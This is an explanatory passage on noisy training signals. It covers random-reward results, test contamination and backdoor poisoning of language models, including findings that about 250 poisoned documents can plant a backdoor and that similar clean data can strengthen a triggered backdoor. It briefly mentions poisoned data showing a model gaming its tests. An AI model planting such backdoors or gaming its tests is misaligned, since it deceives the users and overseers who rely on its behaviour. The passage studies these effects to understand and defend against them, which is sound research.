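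*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to uncertain evidence. The researchers fine-tuned language models on more than 10,000 written scenarios generated from explicit probability models. The correct answer to each question is a calculated probability, so the training data contain noisy observations but no wrong labels. These scenarios resemble the practice tasks that train a network to approximate Bayesian prediction.

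If a grader reverses its verdict at random with probability η, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers is multiplied by 1 − 2η. If the grader always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes answers of that kind more common.

Some 2025 results suggested that the quality of the grader hardly mattered. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a grader that gave out rewards at random. The model's score on the same 500 problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. They traced much of the gain to the model's existing habit of working through problems in code, which became more common during training. Random rewards often failed to improve models from other families.

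Mingqi Wu and colleagues then found that Qwen2.5 models could complete many of the test problems from only the beginning of the text, which suggests that the problems had been in their pre-training data. On newly generated calculation problems, which the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The models' apparent tolerance of a useless grader therefore came largely from recalling problems they had already seen.

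### When clean data makes wrong labels more harmful

Averaging works when correct labels on similar inputs outnumber the wrong ones. An attacker can prevent this by giving the wrong examples a distinctive mark, or trigger, that correct examples lack. However many correct examples the training data contains, none of them then contradicts the wrong ones. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears in an input. Researchers call this hidden response to the trigger a backdoor.

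Because no clean examples contradict the poisoned ones, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned examples. In their simplest experiment, they trained a small network on handwritten digits. The training data included 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The trained network labelled patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7" 9.8% of the time.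 When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, this rate rose to 60.5%. The network almost never made this mistake on digits without a patch.

Elimination explains why. Both "the digits 0 to 4 are sevens" and "anything with a patch is a seven" fit the first training set. The 9,000 clean images contradict the first rule and leave the second, which is the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues give a similar account in terms of regression. When the task and the trigger always occur together, the training data do not determine which of them causes the unusual label, and regularisation favours the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger show that the task is not the cause.

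The same effect appeared in language models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 poisoned examples in which a user named Michael asks for a bird and the answer is an obsolete 19th-century name. The model then answered unrelated questions from Michael like a person of that period in 8.1% of cases. Adding 20,000 examples with other users' names and current bird names raised this to 71.9%, and replies to other users rarely changed. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to prompts like those in the poisoned examples rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

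Clean data strengthens only some poisons. The clean examples had the strongest effect when they closely resembled the poisoned ones in task and format, and unrelated examples weakened the poison. Removing the trigger removed the effect in the experiment where the researchers tried it. The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned examples. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, replied to Michael in the 19th-century manner 77.3% of the time when its training set included 600 poisoned bird names, but only 7.7% of the time when a set of the same total size included 100.

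Tolerant symbolic learners would have the same problem. "Anything with a patch is a seven" is a short rule that accounts for 500 labels, so a learner that minimises description length would add it, just as MaxSynth would add a rule for four mice marked as flying. Clarke and colleagues point out that checking the training data one part at a time can miss the danger, because the poisoned examples may have little effect until they are combined with the clean ones.
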